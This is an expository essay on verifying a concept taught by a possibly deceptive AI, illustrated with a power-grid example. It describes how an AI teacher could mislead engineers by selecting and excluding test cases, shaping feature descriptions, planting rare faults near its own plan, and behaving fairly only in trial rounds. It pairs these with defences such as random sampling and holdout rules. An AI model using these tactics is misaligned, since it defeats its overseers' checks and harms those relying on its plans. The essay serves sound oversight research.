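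Schwartzstein and Sunderam also explain why people accept such a framing. In their theory, a persuader proposes a model of some past data, and the listener adopts it if it makes the data at least as likely as her default model does. Suppose an entrepreneur's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. An investor starts out thinking that any success rate is equally likely, and assumes that the same rate applies to all five startups. She then gives the sixth a 57% chance of success. The entrepreneur suggests that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three startups count. That model gives the sixth an 80% chance.

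In the example, the investor's original view is the true one, but the data fit the entrepreneur's story better. The probability of two failures followed by three successes is 1.7% if the success rate never changed:

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\,\theta^3\, d\theta = \frac{1}{60}$$

If a new rate applied after the second startup, the probability is 8.3%:

$$\int_0^1 (1-\theta)^2\, d\theta \times \int_0^1 \theta^3\, d\theta = \frac{1}{12}$$

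A listener who judges stories by how well they fit the record therefore prefers the false story by five to one. A longer record does not necessarily protect her, because it gives a persuader more places to claim that something changed.

The theory assumes that listeners cannot think of new models themselves, which fairly describes engineers who need an AI to teach them a concept. It also assumes that listeners do not discount advice from an interested party. Schwartzstein and Sunderam relax that assumption in an extension and find that misleading persuasion remains possible. In later laboratory experiments, advisers explained past data to investors, who proved open to this kind of persuasion.

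Held-out cases should help against a story made to fit the past. Schwartzstein and Sunderam suggest in a footnote that if the persuader had to commit to a model before seeing new data, the data would act as a holdout sample and probably reduce the effect of persuasion without eliminating it. They leave the full analysis to others. The suggestion is reasonable for the entrepreneur's story, because later startups would succeed less often than the story predicts. It doesn't help with the page views, which were a real quantity that investors could measure and forecast, because the problem was the weight investors gave them.

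### Can common sense remove the strange concepts?

The obvious reply to Goodman is that people don't take grue seriously. They have a sense of which rules are plausible, and they use it before the test begins to reject most of the concepts that would fit every tested case. If that sense is reliable, the engineers need to worry only about the few that remain.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a training procedure built on this idea, and Beth Barnes explained it under the name imitative generalisation. The procedure addresses a common problem in machine learning. Developers have a set $D$ of cases with known answers and want answers for a new set that differs from it. A neural network trained on $D$ may learn a rule that works there but fails on the new set. In Barnes's example, the task is to identify dog breeds, and every husky in $D$ is standing on snow. "A husky is a large, fluffy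 dog that looks like a wolf" fits these photographs, but so does "if the lower half of the picture is mostly white, it shows a husky". The second rule would miss the huskies in the new set that are standing on grass.

Imitative generalisation searches for a body of instructions and assumptions, $z$, that people can read and use. It chooses the $z$ with the highest value of

$$\log P(z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log P(y \mid x, z)$$

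The first term measures how plausible people find $z$ before they look at the data. The second measures how well someone who assumes $z$ can predict the known answers. Because people cannot judge millions of candidates, neural networks learn to imitate their judgements and carry out the search. People then use the winning $z$ to label a sample of the new cases, and another network learns to imitate those labels. The networks handle only the kinds of cases they were trained on, and the step from the old cases to the new ones depends on people's judgement.

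The second term is in effect a prediction test, and both husky rules do equally well on it, so the choice between them depends on the first term, which favours the "wolf-like dog" rule.

This works for huskies because people know that a dog does not change breed when it walks onto grass. Barnes also considers a version in which $z$ is a neural network with captions on its parts. The caption "husky" could be on a part that detects snow, and the captions would still predict every photograph in $D$. But a person who saw that ears, fur and tail made no difference to that part would reject the caption. The engineers have no comparable knowledge of what should make a difference in a network of thousands of interacting controllers.

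In the 1,024-case example, the engineers' sense of plausibility would lead them to discard the correct concept. The taught concept is "a configuration with enough slack survives". The correct one is "a configuration with enough slack survives, unless these seven features all hold". Both may pass the test, but to someone who doesn't know how the controllers interact, the correct concept seems more arbitrary, for the same reason grue does.

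Critics of Christiano's proposal similarly objected that people are bad at judging the plausibility of even fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason science needs experiments. The reply was that people have nothing better to go on than their own best judgement, perhaps with help from AI. That is a good reason to use their judgement, but it doesn't make their judgement reliable. If the engineers get help from the AI that taught them slack, that AI can also influence what they find plausible.

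A long lesson is even harder to judge, because people can examine only a little of it at a time. For example, a lesson might make three claims about the next roll of a fair four-sided die: it will be 1 or 2, it will be 1 or 3, and it will be 2 or 3. Any two of these can be true together, with a probability of one in four, but all three cannot. If the third claim were "it will be 1" instead, every pair would still have a probability of one in four, but all three claims could be true. An engineer who checked the claims two at a time would get identical results for both sets, and so could not tell which one was contradictory.

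Background knowledge limits what a persuader can achieve, but she may still succeed, as another of Schwartzstein and Sunderam's examples shows. An investor believes that 20% of actively managed funds are good, and will buy one only if he thinks it has at least a 50% chance of being good. One fund did well last year. He assumes that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have such a year, which gives this fund a 43% chance of being good, so he does not buy it. If a broker claimed that only good funds ever do well, he would reject the claim, because good funds are rare and a good year would then be less likely than it is on his own view. She does better by claiming that all good funds and just under 19% of bad ones have good years. This explains last year's result exactly as well as his own view does, but raises the fund's chance of being good to 57%, so he buys it.

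### When people can check only what they can see

People could at least in principle have tested the eight bad configurations apart from the plan. In 2021, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), raised a more basic problem. It considers an AI that predicts what cameras will show if people take a given series of actions. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that all looks well whatever is happening. The AI's internal model may include the tampering even though nothing in the predicted footage reveals it. ARC asks how people could train the AI to report such facts.

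Suppose cameras are filming a diamond in a vault, and people want the AI to tell them whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two ways of answering that such training might produce. In direct translation, the AI reports what its own model of the world contains, in terms people understand. A human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as its answer. Both give the same answers wherever people can establish the truth, so training rewards them equally.

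They differ when appearances mislead. ARC's *ELK prize results* compares a world in which the diamond is safe with one in which a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to hide the theft. The footage is identical, so the human simulator gives the same answers in both.

The same ambiguity can affect a taught concept. Slack might pick out configurations that keep the grid running, or configurations that look to the engineers as if they do. If some configurations damage equipment in a way that no instrument records, the outage records would list them as successes, and a test that used those records as its answer key would count them as successes too. The engineers could then score 100% with a concept that tracked their instrument readings rather than the condition of the grid.

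Better instruments would reveal some of the damage and correct some of the records. But a concept that tracks whatever the engineers can find out would also reflect the new readings, so the two versions of slack would again agree on every case with a known answer. More test cases cannot separate them, because the engineers can only score cases where they know the truth, and the misleading version is right on all of those.

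ARC's worst-case argument shows that correct answers on checkable cases don't rule out a human simulator, but it doesn't show how often training would produce one. Christiano has argued that a human simulator may be simpler to learn because it deals only with matters people can verify. However, it needs a working model of how people reach their conclusions, which an AI that simply reported the state of the vault wouldn't need. The difference between the two does no harm if appearances match reality under the plan. The engineers can't establish that they match by testing slack on old configurations, because the plan is the case they were unable to check.

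## How a teacher can influence which cases are tested

The result of a prediction test depends on the choice of configurations, even when the answer key is accurate and the scoring is fair. The AI that teaches slack can influence that choice without changing any outcomes, mostly by doing things an honest teacher would also do. The engineers therefore can't treat any one of these actions as proof of deception, but they can learn what to look for.

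### Proposing cases and ruling them out

The most direct way for a teacher to influence which cases are tested is to propose them. The engineers have thousands of old records in several formats, and the AI offers to pick out 200 representative ones. The engineers have left it to the AI to judge what counts as representative.

Engineers can catch crude selection with simple counts. If half of all recorded configurations have a certain group of controllers switched on and none of the AI's first 20 do, the engineers should ask why, because a random draw would produce that result only about once in a million tries. Counts are much less useful when the teacher avoids a rare combination, such as the one behind slack's eight failures in 1,024 configurations, because a random draw could easily miss it too.

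Achille and Soatto describe a similar problem in confirming a person's identity from sensor data. A system that only receives data keeps adding examples of the latest trick and remains behind the attacker. A system that controls what it observes can, in theory, end this cycle. Engineers who only check the AI's lists are like the system that only receives data.

The AI can also define which cases belong on the list without editing the list directly. Suppose slack gives the wrong answer for 30 of 500 recorded configurations, an accuracy of 94%. The AI points out that 25 of the records come from maintenance days and says slack was never meant to apply to such days. If 20 of the 30 errors are in those 25 records, excluding those records raises the accuracy to 97.9%.

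The exclusion may be reasonable, since most useful concepts have limits. It is suspicious if the AI proposes it after seeing the outcomes, or if errors are far more common among the excluded cases than among the rest (here, 80% compared with 2%). The engineers should also ask whether the reason for the exclusion applies to the plan. If slack predicts poorly on maintenance days because crews override the controllers, and the plan would have the AI override the controllers every day, the exclusion removes the records most like the plan.

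### Choosing how to describe a configuration

Someone has to decide which features of a configuration to record before anyone can search the records, balance a test or group the errors. Those steps can't use a feature that nobody recorded.

In the small example, slack failed when seven of the ten features all held. If the AI's description leaves out one of those seven, the remaining nine features give 512 possible descriptions, each of which fits two configurations. Slack still fails on eight configurations, but each of them shares its description with one on which slack is right. The engineers could test one configuration for each description, predict all 512 outcomes correctly and believe that they had covered everything. One of the configurations they tested would have the same description as the plan, and that configuration would survive.

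When two records have the same description but different outcomes, the description may be missing a feature, although bad luck on the grid could also explain the difference. The engineers can also compare the description with everything their instruments record and ask why the rest was left out. They may have left it out themselves, because slack is about room on the lines, and someone who has just learned the concept will tend to describe configurations by their lines and forget the controllers.

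### Shaping which doubts seem worth testing

Even if the engineers design the whole test themselves, they will test the doubts they have, which the lessons influence. An AI might spend an hour teaching them about the behavior of long lines in hot weather. The engineers then write 20 hot-weather cases, and the predictions based on slack are all correct. Nobody writes a case about the controllers, because the AI never suggested that controllers could matter.

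An experiment with preschool children shows how teaching one thing can discourage people from looking for others. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 children a toy made of plastic pipes that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection. An adult told some children she would show them how her toy worked, then made it squeak. With others, she did the same but then stopped, saying she had forgotten to write something down. A third group saw her set off the squeak as if by accident, and a fourth saw no demonstration.

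The children who received the complete lesson played for an average of 119 seconds, compared with 133 to 206 seconds in the other groups. They found an average of 0.72 of the three remaining functions, while the other groups found between 1.15 and 1.3. The interrupted lesson is the most informative comparison, because those children saw the same squeak and heard the same introduction but had less reason to think that the adult had shown them everything.

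Bonawitz and colleagues regard the children's behaviour as a rational response to teaching. A teacher who knows the toy and wants to help will show all its functions, so if she stops after one, that is evidence that there are no others. Engineers who trust the AI have the same reason to conclude that it has left nothing out. They can guard against this by writing down their doubts about the controllers before the first lesson. If they no longer have one of those doubts when they design the test, they can ask what evidence resolved it.

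### Choosing a plan beyond the records

Even if the engineers make every decision about the test, the AI can influence how relevant the test is by choosing the plan. Suppose the records include configurations with fast controllers and configurations that import a lot of power, but none with both. If the plan has both, no case drawn from the records will closely resemble it. An auditor who examined how the engineers drew the cases would find nothing wrong.

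New plans are often valuable because nobody has tried them, so novelty alone is a poor reason to reject one. The engineers can ask for the ten recorded configurations most like the plan and list the plan's features that none of them has. They can also ask what they would lose by choosing a plan closer to the recorded ones. If the AI's plan would cut costs by 3% and a well-documented alternative would cut them by 2.9%, they should want a good reason for choosing the AI's plan.

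### Why chosen examples persuade more than random ones

People infer more from an example if they believe that someone chose it to help them. In 2008, Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman proposed a mathematical model of this, which Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, develop in full. If $h$ is a possible concept and $d$ is a set of examples, the teacher and the learner follow these rules:

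$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Under the first rule, the teacher chooses examples by how strongly they would make the learner believe the true concept. Under the second, the learner starts from her prior belief in each concept, $P(h)$, and asks how likely the teacher would be to choose these examples if that concept were true. Each rule depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with what a learner would infer from random examples, then update the teacher and the learner in turn until neither changes.

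The number $\alpha$ represents the teacher's aim. A teacher with a positive $\alpha$ favours helpful examples, and one with an $\alpha$ of zero picks at random among the true ones. Shafto and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1.

A test of the model used a game in which a teacher marks points inside or outside a hidden rectangle and a learner has to draw the rectangle. Students playing the teacher put most of their inside points near the corners. Learners who saw two inside points and believed a teacher had chosen them drew rectangles with those points near the corners. Learners who had picked the points themselves did not tend to do this.

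A computer generated the points that the learners saw, using preset patterns that it placed at random on the board, so no teacher had chosen the points. The learners drew tighter rectangles because of what the researchers had told them about where the points came from.

Engineers who trust the AI could make the same kind of inference about slack. If the AI shows them ten failed configurations that all lacked slack, they may conclude that lack of slack is the only cause of failure. That would be sensible if the AI were a helpful teacher, because a helpful teacher would have included an example of any other cause. Ten failures chosen at random support the conclusion less strongly, and ten chosen to mislead may not support it at all.

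### Teachers who mislead with true examples

*Reasoning in teaching and misleading situations* (Warner, Stoess and Shafto, 2011) extended the model to misleading teachers by making $\alpha$ negative. Such a teacher still shows only true examples, but favours those that lower the learner's belief in the truth.

The experiments used a row of three windows. A boat is behind one window, two neighbouring windows or all three, which gives six possible arrangements. One player, the informant, sees the whole row and covers one window. The other player, the learner, sees the remaining two and guesses whether water or part of the boat is behind the covered window.

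Some views leave only one possibility, such as when the two outer windows both show boat and the middle one must as well. Other views are ambiguous, and then the informant's aim matters. For example, if the left and middle windows show boat and the right one is covered, the boat might fill all three windows or only two. A helpful informant with a three-window boat would probably have shown both ends, so the covered window is more likely to hide water. A misleading informant would have avoided showing both ends, which makes boat more likely. The table gives the probabilities after one round of this reasoning, with $\alpha$ at 1 or −1.

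| What the learner sees | Chance of boat if the informant chose at random | If the informant is helpful | If the informant is misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat, boat, covered | 50% | 43% | 55% |
| Boat, covered, water | 50% | 63% | 40% |

In the first experiment, 32 pairs of students played 48 rounds each. Half the pairs shared a score, so the informant wanted to help. In the other half, the informant scored only when the learner was wrong. The learners knew which game they were playing and placed bets, which the researchers converted into probabilities.

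Learners assigned the right answer an average probability of 0.87 with helpful informants and 0.51, about chance level, with misleading ones. The informants behaved much as the model predicted. When the boat filled all three windows, helpful informants showed both ends 98% of the time, and misleading ones covered an end 99% of the time. Learners also interpreted ambiguous views differently in the two games, in the direction the model predicted.

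The second experiment did not tell learners what their partners wanted. Average accuracy was 0.80 with helpful partners and 0.46 with misleading ones. At the end, learners rated their partners on a scale from −10 (extremely deceptive) to 10 (extremely helpful). Helpful partners averaged 3.94 and misleading ones −2.47, so learners could evidently tell them apart to some extent. However, Warner and colleagues had excluded 15 of the 46 pairs because a player, usually the learner, seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. They suspect that not knowing the partner's intent made the game harder to follow. If so, the averages leave out many of the people who struggled most.

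Comparing the two experiments suggests that a warning does not help much. Learners with a misleading partner reached 0.51 when they knew what the partner wanted and 0.46 when they did not. The comparison is rough because the groups were separate, but the small difference makes sense because learners can know that someone is hiding the truth without knowing what it is.

The learners also had 48 rounds to form an opinion of their partners. The engineers may have hundreds of cases, but a teacher that is helpful on all of them and misleading only about the plan would look the same as an honest one.

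### What suspicion changes

In a later experiment, reported in *What Lies Behind the Data?*, Ransom (2019) showed people the same evidence with and without a reason to distrust its source. The 98 participants were asked to identify the genuine treasure map among four. Each map had a shaded area where treasure might lie, and a few dots marked places where treasure really was. In the misleading trials, the dots fitted closely inside a small shaded area on a false map, which Ransom calls the lure. They also fell inside the larger shaded area of the genuine map.

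Participants who thought a teammate had chosen the dots tended to pick the lure, although they picked another map more than a quarter of the time. When they thought an opponent had chosen the dots, the ratio of lure choices to genuine-map choices fell to about a fifth of what it had been. Their choices best fit a simple model in which people use the dots only to rule out maps and then guess among the rest. They didn't ask what an opponent would most want to hide, which they should have done according to the full theory of misleading teachers.

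For the engineers, this would mean using the AI's examples to eliminate concepts and inferring nothing from what it left out. This caution would stop them from concluding that a lack of slack is the only cause of failure. But they would still have every concept the examples didn't eliminate, including concepts that imply different things about the plan.

Ransom also studied the people choosing the dots. Participants who had to hide the genuine map could give helpful, misleading or uninformative dots. If they thought the other player expected help, they used misleading dots more often, although most still preferred uninformative ones. If they thought the other player was suspicious, they almost always chose uninformative ones. A set of examples can therefore contain nothing misleading and still not be useful. If every plausible concept gives the same answer for each configuration in a test,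 the engineers could score 100% without eliminating any of those concepts. For each proposed case, the engineers can ask which rival to slack it could rule out.

People also seem to prefer this kind of deception to lying. In a preliminary study, 96 psychology students imagined seven situations in which they had a reason to deceive someone. They chose the truth 37% of the time, a true but misleading statement 37%, and an outright lie 10%. One explanation is that misleading statements are harder to detect and easier to deny. An AI trying to deceive reviewers who can check its facts would have a similar reason to avoid false statements.

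### A learner that allows for a hostile teacher

*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner can sometimes make good use of examples that a hostile teacher has chosen. The learners were programs that did tasks such as classifying images, simplifying equations and working out the rewards on a map. At each step, the computer drew a random batch of examples, usually 20, all correctly labelled. A teacher that knew the right answer then picked one for the learner. It picked the most helpful example in most of the experiments, but the least helpful in the adversarial version.

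A naive learner, which treated the chosen example like any other, barely improved under the adversarial teacher, but a learner that allowed for the teacher's aim improved steadily. The second learner compared the chosen example with others in the batch to estimate which answer would make an adversarial teacher most likely to choose it. At the starting settings, this comparison had 2 to 120 times the weight of the ordinary lesson from the example itself, so most of the learner's improvement came from examples the teacher had not chosen.

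The result shows that evidence chosen by an adversary can still be useful, but the learner had a lot of help. The researchers told it that the teacher was hostile and set how strongly it should assume so. It could see correctly labeled examples that the teacher had not chosen, and the teacher had no control over the random batch. The engineers, by contrast, don't know whether the AI is hostile, and they may see only the cases it proposes.

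In a separate test, a learner that wrongly assumed a helpful teacher got no benefit from its method when the examples were chosen at random. Yuan and colleagues think it inferred too much from the examples. People would probably find the calculation even harder, since Ransom's suspicious participants did not seem to attempt anything like it.

The engineers can still ask the AI for the full set of cases it chose from, with their outcomes. If they can get that set from an independent source, they no longer need the AI to choose the cases. The next section explains how to draw them without it.

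### When selected evidence is worth more than random evidence

Economists have studied when a decision maker is better off with evidence that an interested party has selected. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* gives the example of an examiner who can ask questions at random or let the candidate pick favourites from a larger batch. Letting the candidate pick can help the examiner, because a candidate who does badly even on favourite questions is almost certainly weak. An examiner who knows about the selection can also expect more from a good candidate.

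*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest results from a larger set with the same number of random results. Whether selection helps depends on how the results vary, specifically on the ratio $f(x)/F(x)$, called the reverse hazard rate, where $f(x)$ is the probability density at $x$ and $F(x)$ is the probability of a result no higher than $x$. When each result is the true value plus random noise, selection always helps if the logarithm of this ratio is concave (its graph curves downwards) and always hurts if the logarithm is convex (its graph curves upwards).

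Suppose the engineers want to know how much spare capacity a new type of controller typically leaves. Each trial gives the true figure plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts. The AI runs ten trials and reports only the highest result. That result is 15.4 megawatts too high on average, so engineers who don't know about the selection will overestimate the spare capacity by that much. But its standard deviation is only 5.9 megawatts, so engineers who know about the selection can subtract 15.4 and get a better estimate than one random trial would give them.

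Selection does harm if the noise is usually small but occasionally very large. Exponentially distributed noise follows this pattern. If its standard deviation for a single trial is the same as before, the best of ten trials has a standard deviation of about 12.4 megawatts. The engineers can correct the average if they know about the selection, but their estimate is still less reliable than one from a random trial.

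To make the correction, the engineers also need to know how many trials the AI ran. If it ran 100 and they assume it ran ten, they will still overestimate by nearly 10 megawatts. In a 2018 working version, Di Tillio and colleagues extend their analysis to cases where the decision maker is unsure about the selection or doesn't expect it.

A favourable result from the economists' model doesn't easily apply to the test of slack. In the controller example, the quantity the engineers want to know affects every trial, so even the best result carries information about it. The fault in slack affects only eight of the 1,024 configurations, and if the AI avoids those eight, the cases it proposes will look much the same whether or not slack fails on them. Engineers who know that the AI chose the cases in its own favour have reason to give a pass less weight, but they still don't know where slack fails.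 However, a wrong prediction on configurations that the AI picked to show how well slack works is strong evidence against slack.

### A teacher that helps to run the test

Researchers studying how an AI behaves in ordinary use have to consider whether it can recognise a test and behave differently. An AI that helps to run the prediction test already knows it is a test, because the engineers have told it what the test is for. It may also know which rounds are practice and which count towards the decision.

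That makes it harder to check the AI's choice of cases in advance. The engineers might ask it for a trial set, find it well balanced, and let the AI choose the real one. A deceptive AI could propose a fair set in the trial and a skewed one afterwards. Any correction the engineers had worked out from the trial would then be wrong too, because the AI would be selecting cases by a different rule. They would learn more by auditing the real set after the AI had committed to it, without having told the AI that they would.

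## Drawing test cases independently of the teacher

An AI that proposes, describes or excludes test cases can steer the engineers away from the configurations where slack fails. It loses most of that influence if the engineers draw the cases at random and also control what happens before and after the draw.

### The procedure

The order of the steps matters because some work only if the AI has already committed itself or cannot yet have information about what comes next.

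1. The engineers fix the pool of cases before the first lesson. They list every configuration with a known outcome, decide which features to record, and write down any exclusions with their reasons. The AI can then no longer propose cases, leave a feature out of the descriptions, or rule out maintenance days after slack has failed on them. Configurations that the AI uses in its lessons leave the pool.
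2. The AI commits to the concept in writing. The text states how to measure slack, how much is enough, and which configurations the concept covers. If the AI later adds an exception, everyone can see that it is offering a different concept.
3. The engineers draw the cases at random. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, which concerns outside audits of AI models, suggest basing the draw on a public value that nobody can predict or influence, such as a lottery result announced after the model is final. The AI cannot fit its concept to a test that does not exist yet.
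4. Someone collects the outcomes from a source the AI does not control, such as outage logs that the grid operator kept for its own purposes. This stops the AI from marking the test.
5. The engineers write down their predictions without consulting the AI, and an examiner scores them by a rule chosen in advance. The AI gets no chance to coach them on particular cases or to argue for a lower pass mark.
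6. The engineers retire the cases. Once the AI has seen the results, it knows what was on the test and could fit its next concept to it.

Couteau and colleagues assume that the owner cannot change the model after learning which cases the auditor will use. That is harder to ensure for a taught concept, because the engineers are testing their own understanding, which a refresher lesson can change even if the written text stays the same. The AI could pass the test honestly and then tell the engineers that slack should be measured a little differently in plans like the one they are judging. So the engineers need to judge the plan as they judged the test cases, from the same text and without the AI's help.

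None of these steps limits the AI's choice of concept or plan.

### How many draws it takes to find a fault

Let $e$ be the probability that one random draw falls in the divergence region, the set of configurations that slack gets wrong. A draw misses the region with probability $1-e$. If the draws are independent, the probability that all $n$ of them miss is

$$(1-e)^n$$

For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this has to be no more than 0.05, so the engineers need

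$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-e)}$$

The table applies both formulas to the grid with 1,024 possible configurations, assuming that every configuration is equally likely on each draw.

| Configurations slack gets wrong | Chance that 100 draws all miss | Draws for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | about 1 in 600,000 | 23 |
| 32 | 4% | 95 |
| 8 | 46% | 382 |
| 1 | 91% | 3,067 |

With eight bad configurations, a test of 100 cases has only slightly better than an even chance of including one of them. The 3,067 draws needed when only one is bad exceed the number of configurations because the formula allows the same one to be drawn more than once. If the engineers set each configuration aside after drawing it, they need 319 draws instead of 382 when eight are bad, and 973 instead of 3,067 when only one is.

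The table is too optimistic because it treats all eight bad configurations as available to draw. One of them is the plan, which cannot be in the pool because nobody knows its outcome. That leaves seven bad configurations among 1,023, so 100 draws miss them all 50% of the time, and a 95% chance of drawing at least one takes 437 draws. If slack gives a wrong prediction only for the plan, no number of draws will reveal the error.

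The calculation also assumes that the engineers investigate every miss, even when their total score is above the pass mark.

The same formula shows what a faultless record is worth. After $n$ correct predictions and no wrong ones, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of $e$ at which such a record would have a probability of only 5%:

$$e_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut to surgeons reporting a series of operations without complications. If nothing has gone wrong in $n$ operations, the risk could still be as high as $3/n$. Similarly, after 300 faultless predictions, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%. The shortcut is meant for series of more than 30, and smaller tests need the exact formula.

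Schut and colleagues gave three of the four grandmasters they taught 12 test positions each. Even if one of them had found AlphaZero's move in all 12, the upper bound on his error rate would have been about 22%. A dozen cases can show that someone has learned something, but they provide very little evidence about rare errors.

Even 300 correct predictions out of 300 don't rule out the fault in the example, because slack is wrong on about 0.78% of configurations and the bound is 1%. With three wrong predictions out of 300, the bound rises to about 2.6%.

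The bound uses only the test results, but the engineers usually know more. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that an upper bound chosen for caution can backfire when people use it in later decisions, and that it is better to state a prior belief and update it on the results. Suppose the engineers put the chance that the AI planted a fault at 5%. If the fault would cover 0.78% of the pool, 300 correct predictions reduce that chance to 0.5%. If it would cover only 0.1%, they reduce the chance to 3.8%, because 300 draws would miss a fault of that size about 74% of the time. An AI that can choose the size of the fault therefore has a reason to choose a small one.

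### From the average case to the plan

All these figures describe a configuration drawn from the pool, but the engineers have to decide about one that the AI picked. Let $P$ be the test distribution, which gives the probability of drawing each configuration for the test. Let $Q$ give the probability that each configuration is the one the engineers have to decide about. If no configuration is more than $w$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$, then for the divergence region $D$

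$$Q(D) \leq w\,P(D)$$

This follows from adding up the probabilities of the configurations in $D$, each of which is at most $w$ times as large under $Q$.

Suppose 2% of the configurations in the pool have fast controllers, but 40% of the plans the engineers expect to judge over the next few years will have them. If the pool and the future plans are otherwise alike, $w$ is 20. A test of 300 cases with no errors then puts the error rate below about 1% in the pool, but only below about 20% on future plans. The worst case would arise if slack gave the wrong answer for about half of the configurations with fast controllers and the right answer for all others. The test would have included about six cases with fast controllers.

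The engineers can fix this by drawing more cases with fast controllers, but only if they suspect that controller speed matters. Couteau and colleagues similarly note that auditing a rare group requires more sampling unless the auditor can sample the group directly. However, a pool of 3,000 records would contain only 60 configurations with fast controllers. Even if all 60 predictions were correct, the upper bound on the error rate for that group would be about 5%.

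For a single decision, $Q$ gives the plan a probability of 1. The plan is not in the pool, so its probability under $P$ is zero, no finite $w$ exists, and the inequality gives no bound however many cases the engineers draw. If the plan were in the pool with the same chance as every other configuration, $w$ would be 1,024, and a 1% bound on $P(D)$ would become 1,024%, which rules out nothing. The engineers would have to push the bound on $P(D)$ below 1 in 1,024, which takes 3,067 faultless draws, the same number as for finding a fault that affects one configuration.

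They could try to fill the gap with simulated configurations. The guarantee would then apply to the simulator's output, and Couteau and colleagues stress that it holds for the real population only if the simulated and real distributions are close. Their method does not check this. In the grid example, existing simulators do not cover networks of this kind.

So applying results from the pool to the plan assumes that the plan resembles the pool in whatever makes slack work. Random sampling cannot establish that, but it makes deception harder. If a concept is wrong on a tenth of the pool, a random test of 100 cases will miss every error only about once in 38,000 tries. To get a bad plan past such a test, the AI has to find a kind of configuration that is rare or missing in the records, and then propose a plan of that kind.

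### Using the same cases again

Outage records are scarce, and a pool of 3,000 provides only seven separate tests of 382 cases. If the AI offers a revised concept after its first one fails, the engineers will be tempted to reuse the same 382 cases, which still seem to be a fair test.

Held-out cases can overstate a rule's accuracy if they were also used to choose the rule. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which an analyst had 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 measured attributes and a yes-or-no label. The labels were random, so no rule could do better than 50% on new cases. The analyst looked for attributes that were correlated with the label in the training set and kept those with a similar correlation in the held-out set. She then combined the 500 strongest into a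 rule, which scored above 63% on the same held-out cases.

Each time this analyst checked an attribute against the held-out cases, she learned a little about them, and the final rule combined what she had learned. She didn't intend to cheat, but an AI that sees the results of repeated tests could do the same on purpose.

The damage depends on how much information about the results gets back to the AI. Dwork and colleagues prove that if a new analysis can depend on earlier results only through $k$ bits, an error with probability $\beta$ on fresh data has probability at most $2^k\beta$. In the example, a test of 382 cases has a 5% chance of missing the fault. If the engineers tell the AI which of eight districts had the most failures, they reveal three bits, and the limit for its next concept rises to 40%. With five bits, the limit is 160%, which guarantees nothing. If they hand over the full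 list of failures, the AI can write an exception for each one and score 100% on the retest.

Telling the AI only that it failed weakens the test much less. The AI could have chosen in advance which concept to offer after each failure, so the engineers are in effect testing a fixed list. With four attempts, the chance that any concept with a fault of this size passes is at most four times 5%, or 20%.

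Dwork and colleagues also offer Thresholdout, a method for reusing held-out data safely. An analyst submits a rule, and the program compares the rule's average scores on the training and held-out cases. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ by more than a cut-off, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. It stops answering after a fixed number of these noisy answers. It also adds noise to the cut-off, so that nobody can work out the held-out scores by probing it. In the simulation with random labels, this prevented the false 63%. In another run, where 20 of the attributes carried real information, the analyst still found a good rule.

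This spares a machine-learning team many fresh cases when it tests hundreds of rules, but it suits the engineers less well. In the simulation, the program treated scores within about four percentage points of each other as equal, so a fault that affects 0.78% of configurations would be too small to register. Dwork and colleagues also report that other researchers have proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient method can keep giving accurate answers when an adversary who knows the true distribution chooses the questions and their number grows faster than the square of the number of cases. An AI that understands the grid better than the engineers do is close to being such an adversary. For a single high-stakes decision, fresh cases are worth the extra work.

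### When checking takes less data than learning

If the engineers need hundreds of fresh cases to check slack, they might wonder whether they could use those cases to find a concept themselves, without the AI. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) studies this choice. A prover, who may be dishonest and have unlimited computing power, offers a rule for predicting labels. A verifier, who can draw some labelled cases at random, has to accept good rules and reject bad ones.

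Suppose first that some rule in the set is perfect, or nearly so. The verifier can then estimate the proposed rule's error rate on a random sample and accept the rule if the rate is low enough. A sample of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to catch rules with an error rate above $\varepsilon$, regardless of the set of possible rules. Finding a good rule without help takes at least on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ cases, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which the rules in the set can assign every possible pattern of answers. If the engineers allowed every rule on ten yes-or-no features, $d$ would be 1,024, and they would have to see nearly every configuration to find a good rule themselves, but they could check a rule somebody else has written with a few hundred draws.

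This is the best argument for letting an untrusted AI teach. The engineers can benefit from a search they could never have carried out themselves, and the guarantee doesn't depend on the AI being honest or less capable than they are. But the guarantee covers only the average error, so the AI can still arrange for the plan to be one of the cases where the concept predicts wrongly.

When no rule is perfect, the engineers can measure slack's error rate, but to judge it they need to know how well the best alternative would do. If slack is wrong about 15% of configurations, it may be the best concept available, or it may be a poor one that the AI prefers because a better one would count against its plan.

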